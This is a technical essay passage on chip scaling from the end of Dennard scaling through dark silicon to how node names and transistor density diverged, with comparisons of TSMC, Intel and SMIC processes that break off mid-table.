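Even before 2004, supply voltage fell somewhat more slowly than Dennard's rule requires. Kogge models it as proportional to 1/κ^0.7 in that period, where the rule requires 1/κ. After 2004, he models it as proportional to 1/κ^0.2, which is nearly constant.

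Clock frequency rose much faster than shrinking can explain. Critchlow estimates that the clocks of leading microprocessors sped up about 3,000-fold in 25 years, or 38 percent a year. Faster transistors account for a factor of about 100, or 6.6 doublings. The remaining factor of 30, or 4.9 doublings, came mostly from better circuits and processor designs.

Much of the design gain came from pipelining, which splits a processor's work into a series of short stages, as on an assembly line, so each clock tick only has to be long enough for one stage. The National Research Council measures the effect by counting how many times a simple circuit could switch during one tick. The count fell from between 60 and 90 at the end of the 1980s to between 12 and 25 in 2003 and 2004, so clocks had sped up about four times more than the circuits.

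Faster clocks, larger chips and the slow fall in voltage all pushed power above the constant level that Dennard's rules predict. Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than its i486 after correcting for the difference in manufacturing process, but it used 23 times as much power, so each instruction used about 4 times as much energy. No microprocessor in the council's data went much above 130 watts, which the council describes as the physical limit of air cooling.

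Designers did not see the limit coming. In *Is Dark Silicon Useful?*, Taylor (2012) recalls a session at a leading conference in 2002 where groups from IBM, Intel and the Digital, Compaq and HP lineage recommended pipelines of 22 to 60 stages. Intel's Pentium Pro had 12 stages, and its last Pentium 4 design had 31. When the power problem became obvious in 2004, most people blamed these long pipelines. Taylor thinks they were mostly wrong. Simpler processors helped for a while, but the larger problem was that voltage could no longer fall.

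### Why the threshold stopped falling

A transistor that is off holds electrons back with an energy barrier, and the threshold voltage measures its height. Heat gives the electrons a range of energies, so a few always have enough to get over. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. With the gate at zero volts, the leakage current is

I_off = I₀ · e^(−Vt / (α · kT/q))

Vt is the threshold voltage, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. I₀ is about 1 microampere per micrometre of transistor width. The factor α describes how well the gate controls the barrier. It would be 1 for a perfect gate and is usually about 1.3.

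A tenfold change in current takes a voltage change of α · kT/q · ln 10. At room temperature kT/q is 26 millivolts, so a perfect gate (α = 1) needs 26 × 2.3 = 60 millivolts. With α at 1.3, the figure rises to 78 millivolts at room temperature and about 96 in a chip running at 100 °C. The National Research Council rounds this to a tenfold rise in leakage for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold voltage.

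Shrinking a transistor does not change this, as Dennard and colleagues had recognised. New materials such as carbon nanotubes would not change it either if the transistor still worked by raising and lowering a barrier.

Consider a chip with a billion transistors, each a micrometre wide, that runs on 1 volt and leaks ten times more for every 100 millivolts. With a threshold of 0.8 volts, typical of older chips, all the transistors together would leak 10 microwatts. With a threshold of 0.3 volts they leak 1 watt, which is still tolerable. Now shrink three times with κ = 1.4 and lower the threshold each time, as Dennard's rules require. A chip of the same size gets twice as many transistors per shrink, but each is narrower and the supply voltage is lower. These changes cancel out, so only the threshold matters:

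| Threshold | Leakage power |
|---|---|
| 0.30 V | 1 W |
| 0.21 V | 7 W |
| 0.15 V | 29 W |
| 0.11 V | 81 W |

After three shrinks, leakage alone would use more than 60 percent of a 130-watt power budget, and after a fourth it would exceed the budget. Leakage had grown in the same way for decades without causing problems because it started out so small.

Designers could have lowered the supply voltage and kept the threshold fixed, but they would have lost much of the speed gain, because the current through a transistor depends roughly on the difference between the two. If the threshold stays at 0.3 volts while the supply falls from 1 volt to 0.71, that difference falls by 41 percent, from 0.7 volts to 0.41. A shrink that should have made the circuit 1.4 times faster then makes it only about 1.16 times faster.

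So for any target speed, there is a best compromise between leakage and switching energy. Raising the threshold reduces leakage but requires a higher supply voltage to maintain speed, which increases switching energy. The National Research Council puts the best compromise at the point where leakage uses about 30 percent as much power as switching. Once chips reached that point, neither voltage could fall much further without sacrificing speed.

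The change has no single date. The council says that leakage began to constrain designs at roughly the 130-nanometre node and affected total chip power by the 90-nanometre node. Kogge calls 2004 the turning point but also says that the voltage fell more slowly from 65 nanometres onwards. He adds that SRAM, the fast memory on the chip, becomes unstable at low voltages, which gave designers another reason to stop lowering the voltage.

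### Thin insulators and long wires

The gate insulator was also reaching its limit. In the late 1990s, chips that ran on 1.8 volts had insulators about 4 nanometres thick. Within a few nodes, according to Kogge, the insulators were only about four atoms thick, and electrons were tunnelling through them. This was the leakage that Moore had asked Mead about in the 1960s. Manufacturers replaced silicon dioxide with materials of higher permittivity, which give the gate the same control over the channel through a thicker layer. That helped, but the insulator could no longer shrink in step with everything else.

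Wire delay also became a problem, as signals could no longer cross a large chip in one clock cycle. With each shrink, the delay of a long wire of fixed length rises by a factor of κ². Designers can reduce this delay with repeaters, small amplifiers placed along the wire. In Kogge's calculation, the delay of a wire across the whole chip then rises only by the square root of κ, or 18 percent for κ = 1.4. But the transistors are also 40 percent faster, so crossing the chip takes about 1.7 times as many switching delays as before.

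Wiring also increased power use. The National Research Council explains that more complex chips needed more layers of wiring, so total capacitance fell more slowly than Dennard's rules assume. Placing wires closer together added capacitance between them. Better insulating materials partly offset these effects.

### The arithmetic at fixed voltage

Dennard's rules keep power density constant by lowering the voltage by a factor of κ, which offsets a κ² increase because power is proportional to voltage squared. If the voltage stays fixed and the clock still speeds up by κ, power density rises by κ². If the clock frequency also stays fixed, power density still rises by κ.

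Energy per switch now falls only as much as the capacitance does:

E′ = (C/κ)V² = E/κ

A chip that has reached its power limit can do only as many operations per second as the energy per operation allows. Computation per area therefore grows by κ, instead of κ³. For κ = 1.4:

| Quantity after one shrink | Voltage falls by κ | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per area | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 |
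| Power density at the old clock | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Power density with the clock κ times faster | 1 | 1.96 |
| Switching operations per second per area, at fixed power | 2.74 | 1.4 |

The number of transistors still doubles, but the power limit restricts how much designers can use them. Taylor gives the example of a chip with four cores, or independent processors, running at 1.8 GHz. Halving all lengths fits 16 cores into the same area. Each could run at 3.6 GHz, but running them all at that speed would exceed the power limit. The designer can instead run 4 cores at 3.6 GHz, 8 at 1.8 GHz or all 16 at 0.9 GHz. Each option doubles the total number of clock ticks per second, as κ = 2 predicts. Under Dennard's rules, all 16 cores would have run at 3.6 GHz, an eightfold gain.

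Assuming that voltage stayed completely fixed is slightly too pessimistic. In Kogge's figures, energy per switch fell as 1/κ^2.4 before 2004 and as 1/κ^1.4 afterwards. At fixed power, computation per area therefore grew as κ^2.4 and then as κ^1.4, so a shrink of 1.4 multiplied it by 2.2 before 2004 and by 1.6 afterwards. If lengths fall to 0.707 of their previous value every two years, computation per area grows 64-fold in a decade at the first rate and 11-fold at the second, while transistor density grows 32-fold in both cases.

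### The move to many cores

Adding transistors to a single processor had also stopped making it much faster. According to Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb at Intel, doubling a processor's transistors makes it only about 50 percent faster. Two processors of the original size can do twice as much work as one, if the work can be split. Simpler cores also use less energy per instruction, and small cores have short wires. From about 2005, processor makers increased the number of cores instead of the clock frequency.

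The National Research Council, reviewing this change in 2011, found that single-processor performance had grown by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years and then slowed sharply. It did not expect the old rate to return. It also warned that extra cores would only postpone the problem, and that power would limit the growth of even many-core computers within a decade. Simplifying a core can cut the energy per instruction by a factor of perhaps 10 compared with the fastest designs, but beyond that the core loses speed faster than it saves energy.

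Software sets a separate limit, which Amdahl's law describes. If a fraction f of a program can run on N cores at once and the rest must run on one, the program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If 95% of a program's work can run in parallel (f = 0.95), 64 cores give a speedup of 15, and unlimited cores give 20. A chip can therefore have more cores than a program can use, even when there is enough power for all of them.

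### How much of a chip would stay dark

In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues combined the two limits to predict how much extra cores could improve performance. In a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, Esmaeilzadeh defines dark silicon as the part of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power constraints.

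The study combined three models. The transistor model used two forecasts of how speed and power would change over five generations, from 45 nanometres to 8. The researchers collected data on 152 real processors for the single-core model, and used 20 of those made at 45 nanometres to work out the least power and area a core of a given speed needs. The whole-chip model covered 12 parallel programs running on several arrangements of large and small cores, including designs that resemble graphics processors (GPUs).

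The model limited the cores to a fixed 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, which matched four cores of Intel's Nehalem design. For each generation, it added cores until it reached either limit or until more cores barely helped. It counted any leftover area as dark.

A rough version of the calculation shows why power limits the number of cores before space does. After five doublings of density, a chip that had room for 4 Nehalem cores has room for 128. Each core uses 31 watts at 45 nanometres. In the more cautious forecast, power per core falls to 22 percent of that, or 6.9 watts, so 125 watts can supply only 18 of the 128. The full model also included smaller and slower cores, which allowed better combinations.

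| | Industry roadmap | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency, 45 nm to 8 nm | 3.85 times | 1.34 times |
| Supply voltage | 0.62 times | 0.84 times |
| Average speedup of the best CPU designs | 7.9 times | 3.7 times |
| Speedup if performance doubled every generation | 32 times | 32 times |

Under the roadmap's assumptions, 21 percent of the core area would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. Density would rise 32-fold, which means lengths would shrink by a factor of 5.7. The speedups of 7.9 under the roadmap and 3.7 under the cautious forecast therefore correspond to effective exponents of 1.2 and 0.75. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues considered the roadmap much too optimistic. It implied that a laptop core from 2011 or earlier would run at nearly 12 GHz by 2024. In the cautious forecast, switching energy falls about 5.9-fold, almost the same as the 5.7-fold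 fall expected from the shrink at fixed voltage.

The headline figure for dark silicon combines the effects of limited power and limited parallel work. When the researchers raised the power budget to as much as 500 watts, 8 of the 12 programs still sped up by no more than 10 times, because too much of their work had to run in sequence. Much of the area was idle for lack of parallel work, and so would not count as dark under Esmaeilzadeh's own definition. For ray tracing, a graphics task that splits up almost perfectly, the best design at 8 nanometres had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent dark silicon. The predicted idle fraction therefore depends as much on the choice of programs as on the transistors.

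Most of the model's other simplifications raised its performance predictions. It ignored delays between cores and the power used by memory circuits outside them. The fixed power budget lowered the predictions, since a manufacturer can exceed it by selling a hotter chip.

### Slower clocks and specialised circuits

Within months, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar replied in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011) that designers should keep more cores on and slow them down. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had left out designs that lower the clock without lowering the voltage, because lowering both saves more power. But once the voltage has reached its minimum, only the clock can be lowered further.

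Slowing the clock slows most programs less than proportionally, because processors spend so much time waiting for memory. Bin Sohail and colleagues derive from typical values that a program spends 80 percent of its time waiting. Halving the clock then doubles only the other 20 percent, so the program takes 1.2 times as long. Each core uses half as much switching power, so twice as many can run, and together they do 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as much work. If a program never waits for memory, the slower clock exactly cancels the benefit of the extra cores.

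In their model, slowing the clock outperformed leaving part of the chip dark by 81 percent on memory-heavy work at the 11-nanometre node, and roughly matched it on work that mostly computes. These results depend on memory that can serve all the extra cores at once and programs that can use them. The slower chips still performed worse than they would have without a power limit. The reply makes a convincing case for slowing the clock when power is limited, but doing so does not restore the old rate of growth.

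Specialised circuits instead reduce the energy per operation. A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy fetching instructions, decoding them and moving data around. In Taylor's figures for a simple processor, the circuits that do the computing use 38 percent of the energy. His group automatically generated small coprocessors for particular pieces of software, which cut the energy per instruction from 91 picojoules to 8. At fixed voltage, saving as much would take about seven shrinks by a factor of 1.4 each.

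Hardavellas (2012) proposed filling chips with specialised circuits and powering only the ones that suit the current task. This would put dark silicon to use, since power is scarcer than chip area. The National Research Council reported that fully custom chips were about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than general-purpose processors made with similar technology. It also reported that designing one typically cost 20 to 50 million dollars, which only a large market could justify. Specialising a circuit gives a large energy saving only once, and after that the circuit improves with each shrink at the same slow rate as any other.

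Some engineers suggested making smaller chips. Taylor pointed out that if the silicon in a $200 chip costs $10, halving its area saves $5, and halving it again saves only $2.50. A competitor who used the area for something useful would have the better product. Packing the same power into a smaller chip would also make it hotter.

### How the predictions fared

The prediction about clocks held up well. *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (Suarez, Amaya and colleagues, 2025), a review of high-performance computing, dates the end of steadily rising frequencies to around 2004, and the roadmap's 12 GHz cores never appeared. Extra computing power came instead from more cores, and later from GPUs, which have thousands of simple arithmetic units and run at lower clock frequencies than ordinary processors.

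Core counts initially grew about as slowly as expected at fixed voltage. Taylor observed in 2012 that chips had gone from 4 cores at 65 nanometres to 8 at 32 nanometres, with little change in clock frequency. Core counts therefore grew by a factor of 1.4 per generation, although density alone would have allowed a factor of 2. Manufacturers used the remaining area for memory and other circuits, so power may not explain all of the difference.

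The power budget later rose. *Toward Extreme-Scale Processor Chips* (Torrellas, 2016) lists a 72-core, 260-watt Intel processor from October 2016, which has twice the power of the Nehalem chip behind the 2011 study. At fixed voltage, doubling the power adds as much computation as two shrinks by a factor of 1.4 each. Many supercomputers now pipe water directly to their processors, as Suarez and colleagues describe, so the limit for air cooling no longer applies to them. Gaining performance by raising power increases the electricity bill in proportion, whereas a shrink under Dennard's rules did not.

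The predicted idle fraction is harder to check. Semiconductor Engineering's *Is Dark Silicon Wasted Silicon?* reports a 2014 talk by Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM, with projections that about a third of a chip would be dark at 20 nanometres. That is higher than the 21 percent Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues predicted for 22 nanometres, but it is also a projection, so it does not confirm theirs. A direct count would depend on how dark silicon is defined. Taylor also counts circuits that run slowly or only some of the time, such as a large memory cache that a small program does not need. By that definition, chips already had plenty of dark silicon in 2012. Designers who know the power limit also avoid adding cores that could never run, so the limit changes their designs instead of leaving those cores idle.

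The responses turned out to be compatible. GPUs combine many slow cores with some specialisation. Suarez and colleagues confirm that programs limited by memory lose little performance at a lower clock speed, and some computing centres reward users who choose a lower speed.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues warned that within three to five years chipmakers might find new transistors not worth paying for, which could end Moore's law. They were wrong about the economics, and manufacturers have continued to introduce denser processes through 2026. They assumed general-purpose programs that could not keep many cores busy, but much of the later demand came from work that can be split across cores as easily as ray tracing, including training neural networks.

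## 2011 to 2022: node names stop measuring a length

Transistor density kept rising after supply voltage stopped falling, but node names became a poor guide to how much. Most of the important features on a "7 nm" chip are considerably larger than 7 nanometres. Logic density depends on the size of the standard blocks from which designers assemble circuits. The width and height of these blocks have shrunk by different amounts, partly through finer printing and partly through better arrangement of their contents.

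### How names parted from dimensions

Until the mid-1990s, a node's name gave the length of a transistor's gate, which was about half the pitch of the wires. According to Courtland (2013), in *The Status of Moore's Law*, chipmakers then began etching away the ends of the gates after printing them to get faster clocks, so gates shrank faster than other features. Intel's 0.13-micrometre process of 2001 had gates only 70 nanometres long, about half the length in its name.

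Gate lengths then shrank more slowly, and the node names fell below them. Intel's 22 nm process of 2011 introduced the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel Moore, gives the process a fin width of 8 nanometres, a wire half-pitch of 40 nanometres and a gate length of 26 nanometres, none of which matches the name. Mark Bohr of Intel told Courtland that the gate length was 35 nanometres, which doesn't match it either.

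Companies kept multiplying the names by about 0.7 because customers could still take each such step to mean a doubling of transistor density. Intel's densities followed this pattern well for a while. Mistry (2017), in *10 nm technology leadership*, gives the company's logic densities as 3.3, 7.5 and 15.3 million transistors per square millimetre at 45, 32 and 22 nm. Density grew by factors of 2.3 and 2.0, compared with the 2.0 and 2.1 implied by the names.

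The foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then broke this link too. GlobalFoundries planned to build its first 14 nm chips with the wiring of its 20 nm chips, so the new chips would be no denser. It justified the new name by their greater speed and energy efficiency, and one of its executives told Courtland that customers who saw that value did not care about the name. In 2019 Philip Wong, then head of research at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, compared node numbers to the model numbers of cars (Cutress, 2019, *Hot Chips 31 Keynote Day 2*).

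This also explains why people date the break differently. Intel (2021) puts it in 1997, when names stopped matching gate length. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* puts it after 20 nm, when names stopped matching density as well.

Intel made its remark about 1997 while renaming its own processes. It called an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", which lowered the number in the name by 30 percent. But WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* explains that Intel had widened the gate pitch of its fastest transistors from 54 to 60 nanometres, which cut their density by a tenth. Intel had a reasonable case for the new name, since its 10 nm process was already slightly denser than what TSMC called 7 nm.

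### The area of a standard cell

Designers build logic from standard cells, ready-made circuits that sit side by side in rows of equal height. One of the simplest is the two-input NAND gate, which has four transistors. Gates run up and down the cell at a fixed pitch, so its width is a whole number of gate pitches. Wires run across the cell, and each lane for a wire is a track. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* gives the height as the number of tracks times the pitch of metal 2, one of the lowest wiring layers. (Engineers number the layers upwards from the transistors, and recent processes start at metal 0.)

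If n is the number of gate pitches, G the gate pitch, T the number of tracks and M the metal 2 pitch, then

cell area = (n · G) · (T · M)

TSMC's N7 process has a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a metal 2 pitch of 40 nanometres, and its densest cells are six tracks tall. A NAND gate of this height is four gate pitches wide, so it measures 228 by 240 nanometres. It contains four transistors, which gives a density of 73 million transistors per square millimetre.

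Only G and M are lengths that finer printing can reduce. The numbers n and T depend on how designers lay out the cell, and reducing either raises density without shrinking G or M.

### Intel's step from 14 nm to 10 nm

Intel published enough dimensions for its 10 nm process to separate these effects. Mistry gives the gate pitches and the cell heights, with cell height falling from 399 nanometres in the older process to 272 in the new one. TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018), a study of a finished chip, found that the new cells were 6.2 tracks high, which implies a track pitch of about 44 nanometres. The older cells were 7.7 tracks high if their tracks were spaced at the older process's tightest pitch, 52 nanometres.

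| Change | 14 nm | 10 nm | Gain in density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 70 nm | 54 nm | 1.30 |
| Track pitch | 52 nm | 44 nm | 1.19 |
| Tracks per cell | 7.7 | 6.2 | 1.24 |
| Gate contact | beside the transistor | above the transistor | about 1.11 |
| Dummy gates between cells | two | one | about 1.25 |

The product of the gains is about 2.6. Intel's own densities, 37.5 and 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, give a ratio of 2.7. Rounding in the last two rows could account for the difference.

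Tighter pitches contributed a factor of 1.54. Using fewer tracks made the cells shorter by a further factor of 1.24, and the two layout changes contributed another factor of about 1.4. Tighter pitches therefore account for 0.6 of the 1.4 doublings. Moore similarly found that "cleverness" contributed more than finer lines between 1959 and 1975.

Intel also advertised a minimum metal pitch of 36 nanometres, down from 52. That is a much larger shrink than the table shows for the tracks, because the 36-nanometre wires were in a different layer from the one that set the cell's height.

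### Shorter and narrower cells at the same pitch

Engineers call this kind of work design-technology co-optimisation, because they change the manufacturing process and the layout of the cells together. It became more important as pitches got harder to reduce. One gate pitch has to fit the gate, the insulating spacers on its sides and a metal contact. TechInsights points out that each of these has its own physical limits. Copper wires need a sheath that stops the copper from leaking into the surrounding material. The sheath cannot get much thinner, so as wires get narrower, copper makes up less of each wire and resistance rises.

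In a flat transistor, a wider channel carries more current but takes up more of the chip. In a FinFET, current flows along the sides of an upright fin, so a taller fin adds channel width without adding area. The fins in Intel's 10 nm process are 53 nanometres tall and 34 nanometres apart. Their two sides provide 106 nanometres of channel width for every 34 nanometres of chip, a ratio of about three. The fins in the 14 nm process were about 42 nanometres tall and 42 nanometres apart, a ratio of only two.

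A transistor normally uses several fins side by side. When each fin carries more current, designers can remove one and make the cell shorter. The first FinFET processes had three or four fins per transistor, and the densest cells of TSMC's N7 have two. A transistor with four fins can lose at most three, and each removal reduces the current by a larger fraction than the one before.

Reducing a cell's height from 7.5 tracks to 6 makes it 20 percent shorter. But it also leaves fewer routes for connecting the cell's terminals to the wiring above, and the cell is unusable if those connections cannot be made.

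**Contacts over the gate.** A gate needs a metal contact to receive its signal. Manufacturers used to place it in a gap beside the working part of the transistor to avoid short circuits with neighbouring contacts. Placing it directly above the transistor frees that gap, but manufacturers can do this only once.

**Single breaks between cells.** Neighbouring cells in a row need electrical isolation. This once took two dummy gates, and newer processes use the space of one, a saving that also cannot be repeated. It narrows a NAND gate from four gate pitches to three, but a large cell only from, say, twenty to nineteen. TSMC's N6, a revision of N7, shows the effect of this change alone, since density rose about 19 percent while the gate pitch and cell height stayed the same.

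CMOS requires two opposite kinds of transistor, and each cell has a row of each. Intel 4, the successor to Intel 7, reduced the gap between the rows from two units of the layout grid to one. WikiChip Fuse estimates that this change alone reduced cell area by about 11.5 percent. The gap can shrink by at most one more unit.

**Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography** prints with light of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in older machines. A single exposure on an older machine cannot produce a pitch much below 80 nanometres, so manufacturers make finer layers through several rounds of printing and etching. The EUV wavelength is 14 times shorter, but the mirrors collect less of the light than the older lenses did, so by ASML's rule the finest possible pitch improves only about 3.5 times. According to the analyst Dick James, one EUV mask replaces five older ones for one wiring layer of TSMC's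 5 nm process. EUV does not shorten a cell by itself, but it makes tight pitches easier to print. The change of wavelength is another one-off gain, although better optics can still improve the resolution.

Intel 4 relied heavily on these methods. WikiChip Fuse calculates that tighter pitches alone would have raised density to 1.22 times that of Intel's 10 nm process, and that co-optimisation contributed a further factor of 1.5. The largest part came from cutting the fins per transistor from four to three. Intel reported that the new cells were 0.59 times as tall as the old ones, but TechInsights' *Correctly Understanding the Intel 4 Scaling Value* puts the figure at about 0.77 for an equal number of fins.

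### Measuring density directly

In 2017 Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, proposed that companies publish a density instead of relying on names. He rejected the simplest measure, gate pitch times metal pitch, because it ignores the design of the cells. He also rejected dividing a chip's transistor count by its area, because the result depends heavily on how much memory the chip has. His formula, which the industry had used before, combines a small cell with a large one:

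D = 0.6 · (transistors in NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 · (transistors in flip-flop / its area)

A flip-flop is a common circuit that stores one bit between clock ticks. Bohr wanted companies to report SRAM cell size separately, because the amount of SRAM varies so much between chips.

In Intel's 10 nm process, a NAND gate is three 54-nanometre gate pitches wide and 272 nanometres high, which gives 90.8 million transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* assumes a flip-flop with 32 transistors in 19 gate pitches, which gives 114.7 million. The weighted average of the two is 100.3 million, close to Intel's figure of 100.8 million. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* assumes a denser flip-flop and gets 102.9 million.

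Bohr had a stake in his formula, which made Intel look good at a time when its rivals' node names had smaller numbers. It is still a better guide than the node names, because anyone with a microscope can check the dimensions it uses.

A formula does not prevent people from quoting different densities for the same process, and TSMC's N7 is a good example:

| Density of TSMC N7 (millions per mm²) | Where the figure comes from |
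|---|---|
| about 65 | cells 300 nm tall, for speed |
| 90.6 | cells 240 nm tall, gate pitch 57 nm |
| 91.2 | a separate estimate for the same cells |
| 101.9 | gate pitch 54 nm, which the process allows |

The first and third figures come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*, the second from Angstronomics, and the last from SemiWiki, which notes that the cells in use have a pitch of 57. The choice of cell matters most, because one process offers both dense and fast cells, and designers mix them.

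The errors were larger for TSMC's next process, N5. TSMC said that logic would be up to 1.84 times denser. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* multiplied an estimate for N7 by that figure and got 177 million transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics later measured the cells in an Apple chip at 210 nanometres tall with a gate pitch of 51 nanometres, which gives 137.6 million, or 1.52 times the density of N7. TSMC had based its ratio on the area of a whole processor core, which depends on the speed the designer aims for, so its claim may still have been true. But Apple's first N5 chip averaged 134 million, which fits the measured cells much better than the estimate of 177 million.

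Finished chips can also gain less density than their cells do. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, told Courtland that density in actual products had risen by a factor of about 1.6 per node since 2007 instead of doubling. Designers had been adding circuits for error correction, redundancy and unstable memory cells, which took up some of the space the shrink had freed.

Two proposals from 2020 tried to replace the names. Paolo Gargini, who chairs an international industry roadmap, suggested quoting the gate pitch, the metal pitch and the number of layers of transistors. The roadmap's label for 5 nm was G48M36T1, meaning a gate pitch of 48 nanometres, a metal pitch of 36 and one layer. Angstronomics measured a gate pitch of 51 nanometres and a tightest metal pitch of 28 on an N5 chip, so the roadmap's figures did not match the leading 5 nm process.

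*A Density Metric for Semiconductor Technology* (2020), by Wong and other academics, combines the densities of logic, main memory and the connections between them. The group wanted a measure that rises with progress and never reaches zero, partly because shrinking node names made the field look finished to students. But the group left open how to measure logic density. In *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*, Samuel Moore gave 38 million logic transistors per square millimetre as an example of the best available technology. A few months later he gave the group's example as 260 million, though manufacturing had not improved sevenfold in between. The highest published value he cites, 286 million, comes from an array of SRAM, which packs more tightly than logic.

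### Tighter wires than Intel, the density of TSMC's N6

Comparing processes by a single pitch can be misleading. The Chinese foundry SMIC cannot buy EUV machines because of United States export controls, but it makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip on a process named N+3, which reached the market in late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut the chip open and measured a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nanometres. Intel's Panther Lake laptop processors, made on its much newer 18A process, have a minimum metal pitch of 36 nanometres.

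If density followed the square of that pitch, N+3 would be 23 percent denser than 18A. Ahmad and Wagner put it at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, about 38 percent below 18A's densest cells. Its closest match is TSMC's N6, at 107.7 million:

| | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Metal 0 pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm |
| Metal 2 pitch | about 40 nm | 40 nm |
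| Cell height | 240 nm | 228 nm |
| Tracks | 6 | 5.7 |
| Density (millions per mm²) | 107.7 | 113.4 |

The tight wires are in metal 0, which makes connections inside a cell. SMIC used the tighter pitch to fit in more wires, so N+3's cells are hardly shorter than N6's. N+3 has five metal 0 signal wires between the power lines at the top and bottom of each cell, and N6 has four. Five wires have six gaps, which take up roughly 6 × 32.5 = 195 nanometres, and four wires have five gaps, which take up roughly 5 × 40 = 200. N+3's entire density advantage is the ratio of the cell heights, 240/228, or 1.05. Gargini's metric would give 1.23.

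The extra wires still help because they give designers more ways to connect a cell. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2026), in *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration*, note that advanced processes use different pitches for the gates and the lower wires to make wiring easier. SMIC fits three metal 1 wires into the width of two gates, while N6 fits two. SMIC also places contacts over the gate, which N6 does not.

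Intel could use looser wires because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, leaving all the wiring on the front for signals. Panther Lake also relies heavily on Intel's faster, less dense cells. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparisons, these cells have about 164 million transistors per square millimetre, which is still 1.4 times as dense as N+3.

Intel is well ahead by either of two estimates, but its exact lead is uncertain. Ahmad and Wagner's 38 percent implies about 184 million for 18A's densest cells. Martins and Kobylinska, in *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, quote 238 million from TechInsights and warn that such figures depend on the assumed mix of cells.

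The cell formula agrees better with measurements of the Kirin chip itself. The gate pitch fell from 63 nanometres in SMIC's previous process, N+2, to 57, and the cell height fell from 252 to 228, so the formula predicts an 18 percent reduction in area. One type of processor core with almost the same design shrank by about 22 percent, and Ahmad and Wagner attribute the additional reduction to better layout. If area followed the square of the metal 0 pitch, which fell by 19 percent, the reduction would have been 34 percent.

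SMIC can still make a few of the one-off improvements. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, the level of TSMC's N5, with a gate pitch of 54 nanometres and cells 198 nanometres tall. SMIC would have to give up one of the five metal 0 wires and narrow the gap between the two kinds of transistor. It would also need more rounds of patterning on further layers, which would raise the cost.

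### When width and height shrink differently

The original argument for the square used one scaling factor for every length. For modern logic there are at least two. If the gate pitch shrinks by a factor of κx and the cell height by κy, and changes in layout contribute a separate factor s, then

D′ = s · κx · κy · D

| Comparison | κx (gate pitch) | κy (cell height) | s (layout) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
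| Intel 14 nm to 10 nm | 1.30 | 1.47 | 1.41 | 2.69 |
| TSMC N7 to N6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| TSMC N7 to N5 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Intel 10 nm to Intel 4 | 1.08 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| TSMC N6 to SMIC N+3 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The gain in density is still exactly κx · κy, and its square root, √(κx · κy), can be defined as an average shrink. For Intel 4 the average is 1.35, but nothing on the chip shrank by that amount. The cells became 8 percent denser across their width and 69 percent denser over their height, and much of the gain in height came from removing a fin. If κ is the shrink in the tightest wire pitch, the effective exponent relating it to density is 2.7 for Intel's step to 10 nm, 1.2 for TSMC's step to N5 and 0.25 for the comparison of N6 with N+3. A forecaster therefore cannot expect to get the density gain by squaring the shrink in a published pitch.

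If the gate pitch stops shrinking, density rises only as cells get shorter, and doubling it requires cells half as tall. A uniform shrink would double density with cells 0.7 times as tall and 0.7 times as wide. The gate pitch is already close to its practical limit, which Ahmad and Wagner put at 48 nanometres so far, even with EUV. Reducing the pitch from N5's 51 nanometres to 48 would raise density by only 6 percent.

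## 2022 to 2026: density gains from 3 nm to 1.4 nm

TSMC began volume production on its N3 process in late 2022 and on N2 three years later. It plans to follow them in 2028 with A14, named for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. If node names still measured lengths, A14 would fit almost 13 times as many transistors into the same area as N5, the 5 nm process of 2020. Multiplying TSMC's stated gains for each process step gives only about 2.4 times for logic and 1.8 times for a whole chip. Logic density has grown less than the names imply because pitches now shrink slowly, and whole-chip density has grown even less because memory has hardly shrunk.

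### Stated gains since N5

TSMC publishes two kinds of density gain. Logic density covers only standard cells. Chip density covers a mix of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. Analogue circuits handle continuously varying signals, such as radio waves. Each gain in the table is relative to the process in the second column.

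| Process | Compared with | Logic density | Chip density | SRAM bit cell | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N7 | 1.84 | – | 0.021 µm² | 2020 |
| N3 | N5 | 1.6–1.7 | – | 0.0199 µm² | late 2022 |
| N3E | N5 | about 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.021 µm² | late 2023 |
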